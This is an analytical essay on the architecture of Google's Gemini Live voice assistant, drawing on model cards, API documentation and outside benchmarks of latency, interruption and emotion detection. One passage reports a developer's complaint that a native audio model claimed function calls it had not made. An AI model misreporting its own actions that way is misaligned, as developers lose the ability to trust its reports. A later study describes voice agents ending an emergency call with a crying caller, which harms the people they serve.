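At first, Gemini probably didn't generate the app's voice. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists the inputs and outputs of each recent model. The Gemini 1.5 models, Google's main family when the app launched, accept audio but produce only text. Gemini 2.0 Flash can also produce images. Audio output appears only with Gemini 2.5, as an experimental or preview feature. If the app ran on Gemini 1.5 or 2.0 Flash in 2024, a separate synthesiser must have spoken its replies. The list doesn't show whether Gemini received the user's audio or only a transcript,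 so the first version could have been an ordinary cascade.

At its I/O conference in May 2025, Google showed a version of Gemini 2.5 that generated its own speech. Two weeks later, Bapna and Sainath (2025) wrote in *Advanced audio dialog and generation with Gemini 2.5* that Gemini "reasons and generates speech natively in audio". Developers could try a preview at that point. Google released "native audio output" to all users of the app on November 12, after a limited release in October.

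Google didn't name the model behind the November update. Android Authority's *Gemini Live's native audio model helps it speak more like a human* (2025) inferred that it was probably Gemini 2.5 Flash native audio, because Google had released a developer preview of that model in September and described it in similar terms. In December, Google's Xu and Sainath announced in *Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions* that an updated Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio had started to reach Gemini Live. The inference about November was therefore very likely right, though Google has confirmed the model only for the December version.

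Gemini 3.1 Flash Live came out on March 26, 2026. Fortin and Schaeff (2026) wrote in *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* that it responded faster than its predecessor, recognised pitch and pace better, and was better at ignoring noise from traffic or a television. They didn't explain what Google had changed. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* now lists the model as a "legacy" preview and recommends Gemini 3.8 Live instead.

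### Half-cascade and native audio

In mid-2025, Google's *Get started with Live API* gave developers a choice of two ways to generate speech. A half-cascade model takes in audio directly and generates a text reply, which a text-to-speech system then converts to speech. A native audio model generates the speech itself.

The difference affects tone. If the traveller sounds worried when asking about the last train, a half-cascade model can detect the worry and produce reassuring words. But unless the software also passes on style instructions, the synthesiser receives only those words and may read them too cheerfully. A native audio model can adapt both the words and the delivery.

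Google listed its Gemini 2.0 Flash model for the Live API as half-cascade, so the developer product of that generation was not a full speech-to-speech system. It listed one Gemini 2.5 Flash model as half-cascade and two others as native audio, so the version number alone isn't enough to tell which type a model is. Google Cloud's *Live API*, documentation for cloud customers from June 2025, describes the audio output as "synthesized speech", which could loosely cover either type.

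Google advised at the time that native audio sounded more natural and handled languages better, while half-cascade was more reliable in production, especially when the model used outside tools. Google later withdrew the half-cascade models, which annoyed some developers. In *Bring back the Half Cascade gemini-live-2.5-flash-preview model*, BarricadeBandit estimated that the old model had called functions correctly 90 to 100% of the time, and complained that the new one often reported function calls it hadn't made. This is one developer's impression, but it matches Google's earlier advice.

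Native audio's problem with function calls seems to have shrunk. Google ran a spoken version of a test in which models have to make several dependent function calls, and published the scores in its model card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (Google DeepMind, 2026). The native audio model of September 2025 scored 66.0%, the December version 71.5% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live 90.8%. Google gave no score for a half-cascade model, so it's unclear whether or when native audio caught up.

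Developers also lost the option of receiving text without speech, which some had used to give Gemini a cloned voice from another company's synthesiser. According to a reply relayed by one developer in the thread, Google suggested requesting audio and switching on the transcript, which means paying for speech they don't use. A half-cascade model finishes some text before generating speech, so it can easily return the text alone. The loss of the option is consistent with a model that has no such separate stage, but that model may still generate text. Moshi and Kimi-Audio both generate text alongside their speech, and Google may have chosen not to offer Gemini's text separately.

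### What the Gemini 2.5 report discloses about audio

*Gemini 2.5* covers audio in one paragraph. According to the paper, Google trained Gemini 1.5 to understand audio, for tasks such as transcription and translation, and trained Gemini 2.5 to generate it as well. The training tasks included text-to-speech and dialogue in which the model takes in audio and video and responds with audio. The Gemini Team used "causal audio representations" so that audio could stream into and out of the model.

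As with Mimi, "causal" means that nothing depends on later sound, so Google can encode a question while the user is still asking it, and the decoder can play the start of a reply before the model has generated the end.

The term "representations" covers both discrete tokens and continuous vectors, so it doesn't show which kind Gemini uses for audio input or output. The team doesn't describe a codec, a frame rate or a detokenizer, or say whether the model generates text alongside its speech. Streaming in both directions doesn't imply that the model listens while it speaks, since Qwen2.5-Omni also streams both ways but still takes turns.

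In the report, the team says that changes to post-training gave the audio models thinking, affective dialogue, contextual awareness and tool use. These skills are therefore at least partly in the models' weights, not only in the software around them.

### Two model cards with a gap between them

For the next generation, Google published model cards, which are short summaries of a model's properties and safety tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. It can therefore store far more knowledge than it uses in computing each step, which helps when replies must be fast. The Thinker in Qwen3-Omni has the same design.

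The model card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which produces both text and audio, doesn't describe how Google added speech output. In the architecture section, Google DeepMind writes only that the model is "based on Gemini 3 Pro" and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card. That card is of limited help because Gemini 3 Pro accepts text, images, video and audio but produces only text.

"Based on" could mean that Google trained Gemini 3 Pro further to produce audio, or that it trained a smaller model to imitate it. The second seems more likely given the name, since *Gemini 2.5* describes this kind of distillation as the method for models of Flash size and below in the previous generation. Thor Schaeff, who works on developer experience at Google DeepMind, said in an April 2026 conference talk, *From Transcription to Live Music*, that Google builds dedicated audio models on top of its Gemini 3 research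 (Schaeff, 2026). That makes a separately trained voice model more likely than a setting of the general one, but it doesn't show how Google trained it.

Google lists the same knowledge cutoff, January 2025, for Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. Cutoffs therefore don't help to date the base models behind Gemini Live, although they did help with OpenAI's voice products.

The card does show how much the voice model depends on reasoning before it answers. On Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning problems that OpenAI also uses, the outside testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 70.5% at the lowest thinking level and 95.9% at the highest. The lowest level is the default, to keep replies fast. Developers can ask for summaries of the model's thoughts, which suggests that the thoughts are text or something easily converted to it. The model is therefore unlikely to think in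 sounds. When Bapna and Sainath wrote that Gemini reasons "natively in audio", they probably meant that its reasoning starts from the sound of the question and not from a transcript.

### What the Live API's settings reveal

The Live API takes in audio at 16,000 samples a second and returns it at 24,000. The input rate is typical of speech recognisers, while SoundStream and Mimi use the output rate. This is some evidence of separate components for hearing and speaking, as in Qwen2.5-Omni, but it is weak because the half-cascade models used the same two rates and Google could convert between rates internally.

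Developers using the Live API can adjust how readily it detects the start and end of speech, how much earlier audio to include, and how long a silence ends the turn. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* lists that model's defaults as low sensitivity to the start of speech and high sensitivity to its end. These defaults make a stray noise less likely to count as speech, but they also make a pause more likely to end the turn.

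Google says in its capabilities guide that these settings control how the system cuts audio into turns "before being sent to the model". The server's default wait is about 800 milliseconds, compared with 500 in OpenAI's sample settings. Google warns against waits of 100 to 200 milliseconds because they make the system split sentences at natural pauses. The traveller's question could reach the model in two fragments, "When does the, um," and "last train leave?" Google says the model receives such fragments separately and loses the context between them.

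That warning is slightly surprising, since a transformer can normally refer back to everything earlier in the conversation. One explanation is that the audio encoder processes each fragment separately, so the language model receives both fragments but the encoder never relates the sounds across the cut. Another is that the model has already begun to answer the first fragment when the second arrives.

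The speech detector is a separable part, although elsewhere in the guide Google seems to contradict this by writing that "the model" detects speech. Developers can switch the detector off and mark the start and end of each turn themselves. They can also leave it on and have their own app signal the end of speech, which skips the server's wait.

Google Cloud lists a default for Gemini 2.5 Flash that is harder to reconcile with this account. The default is to include zero milliseconds of audio from before the detected start of speech, and Google warns in its guide that this value may clip the first word. Zero would be harmless if the model already had the whole stream. It could also mean that the server applies its own value.

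### Proactive audio and affective dialogue

Google Cloud says that with proactive audio switched on, Gemini responds only to speech directed at the device. If the traveller turns to a friend and asks "Do you have the tickets?", the assistant should stay silent, even though a turn detector would register a complete question.

*A developer's guide to Gemini Live API in Vertex AI* (Saboo and Akil, 2025) presents this as going beyond voice activity detection. In the guide's demonstration, an assistant listens to a business meeting and displays relevant figures without speaking. In another mode, it interjects aloud.

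Google hasn't described how the system disregards background speech, but two of its statements suggest that the model itself does this. Bapna and Sainath wrote that Google trained the system to disregard background speech, a feature they call "conversation context awareness". The Gemini Team uses almost the same term, "contextual awareness", for one of the skills the audio models gained in post-training. Most likely, the model receives the audio and then generates either a reply or some signal for silence. MinMo and *DuplexCascade* make comparable decisions. Google's wording would also fit a separate classifier.

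A model doesn't have to be full-duplex to leave a turn unanswered. The detector can send the finished turn to the model, which can then determine that no reply is needed.

Affective dialogue lets Gemini adapt to the user's tone of voice. Bapna and Sainath note that the same words, spoken differently, can lead to very different conversations. If the feature works as they describe, it can't run on a cascade that passes on only a transcript. This alone doesn't exclude half-cascade, which also takes in audio, but Google offered affective dialogue only with native audio.

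Neither feature was available in Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at launch. On its developer page for the model, *Gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview*, Google tells developers to remove the settings for both because the model doesn't support them yet. Fortin and Schaeff say the newer model still detects tone, so the missing setting doesn't mean it works from a transcript. More likely, Google hadn't repeated or finished the relevant training for the new base model.

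### Twenty-five tokens a second, or thirty-two

Google's *Live API best practices* and its cloud documentation both give a rate of about 25 tokens per second for native audio. An April 2025 version of Google's *Explore audio capabilities with the Gemini API* gives 32 tokens per second for audio files that developers upload.

Prices provide a separate check. In March 2026 Google listed both a price per million tokens and a price per minute for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. For input, these were $3.00 and $0.005:

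$$\frac{0.005}{3.00} \times 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 1{,}667 \text{ tokens a minute} \approx 27.8 \text{ a second}$$

Output costs $12.00 per million tokens or $0.018 per minute, which implies 1,500 tokens a minute, or 25 a second. The table compares all the figures, including the prices of a related translation model from August 2026 and the longest recording that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepts.

| Audio | How the rate is obtained | Tokens per second |
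|---|---|---|
| Uploaded file | Stated by Google | 32 |
| Uploaded file, Gemini 2.0 Flash | About 8.4 hours in 1 million tokens | 33.1 |
| Live API, native audio | Stated by Google | about 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, input | From prices | 27.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, output | From prices | 25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, input | From prices | 25.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, output | From prices | 25 |

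Rounding accounts for the 27.8. At 25 tokens a second, a minute of input costs $0.0045, which Google would round up to $0.005. Google gives the translation model's price per minute to four decimal places, which works out to almost exactly 25 tokens a second, and it states that rate in a footnote to the price. The 33.1 is consistent with a rate of 32, since 8.4 hours at 32 tokens a second leaves about 32,000 of the million tokens for the rest of the prompt.

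Rounding doesn't explain the gap between 25 and 32 tokens a second, however. At 32, a minute of live input would cost $0.00576, which rounds to $0.006, not the listed price. Google evidently counts live audio differently from the uploaded files of early 2025. A plausible reason is that the causal representations in Gemini 2.5 came with a new encoder that produces one token every 40 milliseconds, while the older one produced one every 31. But the two figures differ in date and model as well as in whether the audio is live or uploaded, and Google hasn't explained the change.

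As with OpenAI, a billed token may not correspond to one step of the model. The evidence that the two are connected is somewhat stronger for Google, which says that it tokenizes audio at a fixed rate and warns that the tokens fill the context window. At 25 tokens a second, the 131,072-token window of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live would hold about 87 minutes of audio, far more than the four minutes Moshi's holds.

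Google counts 25 audio tokens a second for both the user and the model, whereas OpenAI counts 10 for the user and 20 for the assistant. Gemini could therefore use one kind of audio token for input and output, though separate components could also run at the same rate. Google's text-to-speech model for Gemini 3.1 also uses 25 tokens a second, and the native audio models offer the same voices as Google's text-to-speech models, so it is plausible that the two kinds of model share a decoder.

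The token rate also gives a rough idea of how much information each token would have to carry. In October 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) described a speech codec for generating dialogue from a script that needed as little as 600 bits a second. At 25 frames a second, that would be 24 bits per frame. A single codebook would need 2^24 entries, nearly 17 million, but two codebooks of 4,096 entries each would be enough. If Gemini Live used such a codec, each billed token would probably represent a frame with more than one codebook entry. Google hasn't connected the codec with Gemini Live, so this shows only that the codec's bitrate could be compatible with the token rate.

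### "Our kind of full duplex"

The website that published Schaeff's talk summarises Gemini 3.1 Flash Live as offering full-duplex conversation. In the transcript, Schaeff introduced it as "our kind of full duplex, um, you know, sound to sound" model, though he said "kind of" so often that he may not have meant it as a qualification. He didn't explain how the model would listen while it spoke. He later described a connection that carries text, audio and video to the model and brings audio back, and he contrasted the model with a cascade.

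Full-duplex was originally a telecommunications term for a line that carries signals in both directions at once, as a telephone line does whether or not both callers are listening. The Live API's connection is full-duplex in this sense, since Google's *Session management with Live API* describes input and output streaming continuously over it. This doesn't establish whether the model processes incoming audio while it is replying.

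Google's documentation suggests that the model doesn't listen while it speaks. If the traveller says "mhmm" while Gemini is listing the trains, and the detector registers this as speech, the server cancels the reply, discards whatever it hasn't sent, and notifies the app, which must discard any audio it hasn't played. A model that listened while it spoke could have recognised the "mhmm" as a backchannel and carried on, but in Gemini Live a rule outside the model stops the reply. Developers can switch this rule off, as Saboo and Akil did in their meeting demonstration so that users couldn't accidentally interrupt the assistant.

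After an interruption, the conversation's history keeps everything the server had already sent, so it can include words the user never heard if the server was ahead of playback. OpenAI's interface has a truncation message to correct this, but Google's guide doesn't describe an equivalent.

The developer page for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which Google updated in the same month as the talk, gives more direct evidence. By default, the user's turn includes all video frames but only the audio in which the system detected activity. A model like Moshi would need the silences as well. In the talk's demonstration, Schaeff twice interrupted a simulated radio host, and each time the host broke off mid-word and then answered him. An activity detector is enough to produce this behavior, known as barge-in, so the demonstration also fits this account.

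Schaeff more likely meant the two-way connection, because every documented step in handling an interruption works without a model that can listen while it speaks. Google could still be running such a model and using the detector only to manage it. The causal representations would allow that, and the zero default for earlier audio is slight evidence for it. This analysis applies to the Live API. The consumer app may handle interruptions with different software, even when it uses the same model.

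## Outside tests of response time and interruption

Outsiders can time a closed voice assistant's responses even though they can't inspect the system itself. These timings are hard to interpret because a listener's wait is the sum of several delays, and the model causes only some of them.

### A latency budget

This budget estimates the delay between the end of the traveller's question about the last train and the start of a turn-based speech-to-speech assistant's answer. The silence threshold comes from OpenAI's sample settings, and the model's times come from Alibaba's calculation for Qwen3-Omni with one user. The network and buffer times are assumed round numbers.

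| Stage | Time | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| The last sound reaches the server | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| The turn detector waits for silence | 500 ms | 550 ms |
| The model produces its first audio token | 217 ms | 767 ms |
| The remaining codebooks and the decoder finish | 17 ms | 784 ms |
| The sound travels back | 50 ms | 834 ms |
| The app fills its playback buffer | 100 ms | 934 ms |

The model and decoder account for a quarter of the wait. Doubling their speed would save 117 milliseconds, while cutting the silence threshold to 200 milliseconds would save 300.

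OpenAI's average of 320 milliseconds for GPT-4o implies that it either started timing after the turn had finished and been detected, or used a very quick turn detector. The budget makes the first explanation more likely, because the network and buffer would leave only 120 milliseconds for detecting the end of the turn and generating the reply. *TurnBench* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) ran OpenAI's silence detector on its own over recorded conversations, and it typically fired 282 milliseconds after the end of a turn, which would leave only 38 milliseconds for everything else. (That is quicker than a 500-millisecond wait allows, so the test may have used another setting.) OpenAI therefore probably timed the model at or near the server, which makes 320 milliseconds plausible but not remarkable.

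Outside measurements are around four times as long. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists a time to first audio of 1.49 seconds for the December 2024 version of GPT-4o Realtime. For the same version, *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) measured gaps of 1.16 to 1.50 seconds between the end of the user's speech and the model's next words.

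*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of GPT-Live in which a program played the recorded lines of a freight carrier. The median time from the end of each line to the first audible sound of a proper answer was 2.44 seconds. By GPT-Live's own timestamps, which leave out transport, it began to answer after 0.8 seconds, close to OpenAI's published figure. About 1.37 seconds of the difference was the audio's round trip through OpenAI's service. The test used one PC on Wi-Fi, so other users may wait more or less.

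### A cascade that answers in 0.6 seconds

Low latency doesn't show that a system is a single model, because the stages of a cascade can overlap. The recogniser can transcribe while the user is talking, and the synthesiser can start speaking the language model's first words before the model has finished the sentence.

*HiThink Turn* (2026) describes a cascade with a module that decides when to speak, working on audio in 240-millisecond chunks. The cascade's mean end-to-end response latency was 0.625 seconds. Gemini Live took 1.30 seconds in an earlier test from the same benchmark series, and *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), an open full-duplex model, took 0.448. The comparison with Gemini isn't fair, because its figure includes an internet connection. Still, the cascade's latency shows that a closed system that answers in 0.6 seconds could be a cascade too.

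One slow cascade doesn't prove that cascades have to be slow. In the Spanish phone test, two cascades built with the open-source frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit had median response times of 2.62 and 3.09 seconds. GPT-Live was faster than both, but its difference from the faster cascade was within the margin of error.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, recorded 12 people making 100 requests that required outside tools, such as booking a flight. After the user finished, the first word took this long on average:

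| System | First tool call | First word |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 2.21 s | 3.95 s |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 3.89 s | 6.36 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash native audio | 4.61 s | 7.03 s |
| Cascade of Whisper, GPT-4o and a synthesiser | 3.15 s | 8.78 s |

The researchers blame the cascade's delay on its sequential design. Their figures only partly support this, since the cascade made its first tool call sooner than GPT-Realtime did. By then it had already transcribed the request and chosen a tool, and it lost most of the time afterwards. (The averages may cover slightly different sets of requests.)

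### Two seconds of silent reasoning

Comparing one model at two settings is more informative than comparing two systems, because the network, decoder and turn detector stay the same. The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet* reports that Artificial Analysis measured the model's response time at 0.96 seconds with minimal thinking and 2.98 seconds with high thinking. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* defines this as the average time to the first audio token over 1,000 spoken reasoning questions. The definition doesn't specify when timing starts, so the figures can't be added to a latency budget.

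The gap of 2.02 seconds is therefore almost entirely reasoning, which Gemini does at high thinking between the end of the question and the first sound. At an assumed 200 text tokens a second, that would be about 400 tokens. This supports the earlier inference that its thoughts are text, although the timing alone would fit any kind of hidden token. It doesn't show whether the model also writes out the words of its reply before saying them.

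By November 2026, the leaderboard showed that other models behave differently:

| Model | Least reasoning: first audio, accuracy | Most reasoning: first audio, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash native audio | 0.63 s, 68.6% | 3.87 s, 90.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0.96 s, 71.3% | 2.99 s, 96.6% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 1.12 s, 71.8% | 1.14 s, 96.6% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini | 0.85 s, 62.7% | 4.28 s, 74.7% |

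GPT-Realtime-2 gains 25 points of accuracy with almost no added delay. Its high setting was slower in May, at 2.33 seconds. OpenAI may have made the reasoning faster, or the model may now start with one of its optional opening phrases and reason while the user listens. The test measures the time until any sound is heard, so a short time to first audio doesn't rule out long reasoning.

### Full-Duplex-Bench: pauses, turns and backchannels

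Most research on the timing of closed systems uses Full-Duplex-Bench, a series that began in 2025. (Lu and colleagues warn that FD-Bench is a separate series.) In the first version, Lin, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Duplex-Bench*, played recorded speech to each system and ran four tests:

- **Pauses.** The user stops briefly in mid-turn, for 0.4 to 1.0 seconds in the real recordings. The system should stay quiet. The score is the takeover rate, the share of cases where it says anything more than a backchannel.
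- **Turn-taking.** The user finishes, and the system should take over. The researchers measure how often it does so and, in those cases only, the time from the end of the user's speech to the start of the reply.
- **Backchannels.** The user talks at length. A backchannel counts if it lasts under a second and has fewer than two words. The researchers compare its timing with that of, on average, 59 people who listened to the same clip.
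- **User interruption.** The user cuts in with a new request. The system should take the turn, and GPT-4o grades the relevance of its answer from 0 to 5.

For the backchannel test, the researchers divide each clip into windows of 200 milliseconds. Let $p$ be the distribution of the system's backchannels over these windows, $q$ that of the human ones and $m$ the average of the two. The mismatch, called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is

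$$\mathrm{JSD} = H(m) - \frac{H(p) + H(q)}{2}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $H$, the entropy, measures the spread of a distribution over the windows. The mismatch is 0 when the timing is identical and 1 when the two never coincide. The table gives the main results, including those for Freeze-Omni, an open system in which a small predictor decides when to speak.

| | Moshi | Freeze-Omni | Gemini Live |
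|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over in a real pause (lower is better) | 98% | 48% | 31% |
| Takes the turn when the user finishes | 94% | 34% | 66% |
| Response latency | 0.27 s | 0.95 s | 1.30 s |
| Backchannel mismatch (lower is better) | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Relevance after an interruption | 0.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

Moshi's latency score makes it look faster than it is. *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics* (2026) points out that the benchmark counts a reply that starts before the user finishes as zero latency. Moshi takes over in 98% of pauses, so it probably starts early quite often, and those zeros would lower its average.

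Gemini's result for pauses reflects Google's turn detector more than its model, because Lin and colleagues let the server's detector divide the audio and trigger the replies. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google listed as half-cascade. The detector's default wait is about 0.8 seconds, according to Google's later documentation. If the pauses were spread evenly between 0.4 and 1.0 seconds, a third would exceed that wait, close to the observed 31%. Real pauses are probably less evenly spread, so the match may be a coincidence.

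Gemini also had the best backchannel score, but 0.90 is still close to no agreement at all.

### Overlapping speech

Version 1.5 tests what happens when someone speaks while the assistant is talking. The user may interrupt, say "mm-hmm" or turn to another person, or a stranger may talk in the background. Lin and colleagues made the user's speech to another person 8 decibels quieter and the background speech 15 decibels quieter, and muffled both. The system should answer the interruption and keep talking in the other three cases. The table shows how often each system responded correctly and how soon it fell silent after the other voice began.

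| Overlapping speech | GPT-4o Realtime | Gemini 2.0 Flash Live | Moshi | Freeze-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 78%, 0.23 s | 33%, 2.20 s | 50%, 1.16 s | 72%, 1.42 s |
| Backchannel | 70%, 0.21 s | 93%, 0.66 s | 6%, 0.42 s | 80%, 0.66 s |
| Speech to someone else | 2%, 0.18 s | 99%, 1.69 s | 19%, 0.87 s | 25%, 1.39 s |
| Background speech | 4%, 0.18 s | 30%, 0.95 s | 7%, 0.54 s | 25%, 0.98 s |

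Two later versions test longer tasks. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan et al., 2025) used gpt-realtime to play a customer who changes requests and interrupts over several turns. When the customer set a fast pace, gpt-realtime as the assistant scored 4.02 out of 5 for handling corrections, and Moshi scored 2.88. The difference probably reflects a stronger language model more than better timing. In gpt-realtime's test, OpenAI's model was also on both sides of the conversation.

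Version 3 is the tool-use test described earlier. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live spoke before the user had finished in 19.2% of turns and gave no spoken answer to 22% of requests. The cascade always answered but interrupted in 33.0% of turns. *Multimodal Duplex Interaction Agent* (2026) argues that these two rates must be interpreted together, since a system can avoid interrupting by waiting until it misses its turn.

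### Why a quick stop doesn't show full-duplex modelling

GPT-4o stopped talking about 0.2 seconds after the user started speaking, whether the user was making a request, murmuring "mm-hmm" or talking to a grandmother rather than to the model. A speaker gets through about one syllable in that time, which is too little to tell these cases apart, so some part of the system was reacting to the mere presence of speech.

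When Jiang and colleagues tested OpenAI's turn detector alone, it detected 99% of real interruptions, typically within 184 milliseconds, but was also triggered by 46% of backchannels and stray noises. GPT-4o's stopping times are almost the same as the detector's, although the recordings and software versions differ. The systems in *TurnBench* that could tell interruptions from backchannels took longer. The best of them detected 95% of interruptions, with 11% false alarms, after about a second.

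After a backchannel such as "mm-hmm", GPT-4o was silent for 1.32 seconds and then, in 70% of cases, resumed its earlier reply. This also suggests two separate decisions. The simplest explanation is that the detector cut off the reply, and the model then received the "mm-hmm" as a new turn and treated it as needing no answer.

Moshi is full-duplex, meaning it listens while it speaks, but it took two to five times as long to stop as GPT-4o, which is turn-based. Stopping speed alone therefore doesn't show whether a system is full-duplex. Barge-in also doesn't require a speech-to-speech model. *TASTE2* (2026) describes a modular voice bot that users can interrupt during playback, although the bot begins ordinary replies only after it detects the end of speech.

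Stopping time also depends on the app that plays the sound. If the server sends speech faster than the app plays it, the app has to discard what it has received but not yet played. This may be one reason why *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured 1.61 seconds for GPT-Realtime-2.1 and 1.74 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, far more than the older GPT-4o's 0.23 seconds. Different models and detector settings could also explain the gap.

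Failing to stop is just as ambiguous. Gemini 2.0 Flash Live kept talking through 93% of backchannels and 55% of genuine interruptions. It may have understood that the backchannels weren't interruptions, but a less sensitive speech detector could also produce both results. Low sensitivity doesn't easily explain why Gemini ignored nearly all speech addressed to someone else yet answered 70% of the quieter background speech, so something other than loudness must have played a part.

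### What would reveal a model that listens while it speaks

Better evidence comes from what a system does while the user is still talking. Dong and colleagues tested 14 models on 4,691 short situations, including some that call for a backchannel. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live produced one in 1.0% of those, GPT-Realtime-2.1 in 0.2%, and Moshi in 6.2%. Raon-SpeechChat, an open model with a special token for backchannels, produced one in 31.0%. When the assistant should have interrupted, for example to warn of a danger, Gemini did so in 1.8% of cases and GPT-Realtime-2.1 in 8.8%. Moshi interrupted in 67.5% but never said anything useful.

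This would be expected if Gemini and GPT-Realtime receive speech only after a detector has decided that the user's turn is over, but it would also fit a full-duplex model that had never learned to do these things. FLM-Audio, for example, is full-duplex but produced a backchannel in only 0.2% of cases. Dong and colleagues call all 14 models full-duplex, including the closed ones, so the label in their title isn't evidence about any of them.

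Changing a sentence while speaking it may be the most revealing behaviour. If the user murmurs "just the short version" while the assistant is listing trains, a model that hears this can shorten the list without stopping. A turn-based model has already generated the rest. In *DuplexAct*, the ten models in the live tests kept talking in 85% of such cases on average, but shortened only 4.5% of those replies. So even the open full-duplex models rarely do this. A cascade could also imitate the behaviour by swapping in a new reply at the next word.

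Backchannels in the Spanish phone test gave a weaker hint of the same kind. An "ok" spoken over the agent led the two cascades to register an agreement in 5 of 30 calls, and GPT-Live to do so in none of 15. There were too few calls to prove much, and the cascades ran with default settings.

A turn detector outside the model is easier to recognise, because changing its settings changes the timing while the model stays the same. In *TurnBench*, OpenAI's silence detector falsely detected an end of turn in 52.5% of mid-turn pauses. The detector that estimates whether the user has finished did so in 1.8%, but it caught only 30% of real endings within three seconds. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, tested as a whole, replied to 66% of endings, after a median of 1.23 seconds. Human listeners typically started 0.15 seconds before the other person finished, which no silence detector can do.

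A system can also act early because its detector made a mistake. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, one user asked for a flight to Rome and then corrected the destination to Milan. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had searched for Rome 2.27 seconds before the user stopped talking. Lin and colleagues attribute this to concurrent processing, but a detector that mistook a hesitation for the end of the turn would have the same effect.

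Overall scores for conversational timing are weak evidence of how a system is designed. On Artificial Analysis' selection of Full-Duplex-Bench tests, the turn-based GPT-Realtime-2 scored 95 to 96% and the full-duplex GPT-Live-1 scored 95 to 97%, depending on the setting. Moshi scored 61%, while PersonaPlex, which is the same network with different training, scored 91%.

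## Outside tests of what the models hear and how they speak

Timing tests measure when an assistant responds, but not whether it detected worry in the speaker's voice. To test that, researchers play it the same words in different tones of voice, so that the transcript stays the same and only the sound changes.

### "Everything's fine", calm and crying

Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, ran such a test on GPT-Realtime-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and the Plus and Flash versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni. They used a speech synthesiser to produce three short passages, each in two tones of voice. A caller says everything's fine, calmly or in tears; a bank customer authorises a transfer, calmly or in fright; and a volunteer signs up, sincerely or sarcastically. They played each clip 20 times and asked the models whether the speaker sounded distressed,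 frightened or sarcastic.

GPT-Realtime-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Qwen3.5-Omni Plus reliably detected the emotion, and they reported it less often for the neutral clips. A text model given only the written words as a control never detected distress or fear, and it detected sarcasm in 5 of 20 runs. Neither closed system can therefore be a cascade that passes on only words, but either could still be a cascade with a separate emotion recogniser, like the system described in *WavChat*.

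Failing the test is less informative, because a model that takes in audio directly can still fail. Alibaba's published design shows that Qwen3.5-Omni Flash takes in audio directly, but the model called both the frightened and the calm customer frightened in every run, and it got sarcasm backwards.

The systems then acted as agents in phone calls where the right decision depended on the caller's voice. In 59 of 60 calls with an emotional caller, they acted on the words rather than the tone of voice. For example, they ended an emergency callback while the caller was crying, and enrolled a volunteer who was speaking sarcastically.

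Some of these decisions changed when the researchers told the systems not to approve a transfer on words alone if the customer sounded pressured. Gemini then escalated all five frightened calls and GPT-Realtime-2 escalated four of five, while each system still approved four of the five calm ones. Tone can therefore affect a decision, but by default it rarely does, which suggests the cause is training more than a missing audio path. After the opening clip, another language model wrote the caller's lines, so the wording of the calm and frightened calls may have differed slightly. The same kind of instruction kept only one of 20 emergency calls open.

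### How much emotion gets through

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, asked models to name the emotion in short recordings, mostly from existing collections of acted and natural speech. They tested Google's general Gemini 2.5 models, but not Google's live voice models or GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models received only audio. The last column shows the score for always choosing the most common emotion.

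| Recordings | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen3-Omni | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional voice | 34.9 | 25.6 | 34.0 | 29.3 | 16.9 |
| Words and voice agree | 37.6 | 30.7 | 36.6 | 42.4 | 26.5 |
| Words and voice conflict | 36.9 | 35.8 | 38.5 | 37.4 | 39.0 |
| Laughs, sighs and other sounds without words | 15.7 | 18.0 | 22.7 | 21.0 | 32.6 |

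Chen and colleagues conclude that the models mostly transcribe. The scores are poor, and in the last two rows no model did better than it would have by always giving the most common answer. But in the first row, where the words give no clue to the emotion, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored twice as high as that baseline, so it must use some of the sound. Qwen2.5-Omni, whose language model is known to receive continuous audio vectors, scored about the same, so a score this low doesn't indicate that a model is working from a hidden transcript.

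A transcript can also lead a model to rely on the words over the voice. When the models received a transcript of the neutral sentences along with the audio, Qwen2.5-Omni fell from 34.0% to 19.8%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro rose to 41.7%. *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (2025) describes a similar reliance on words, with human listeners and a purely acoustic emotion recogniser as controls.

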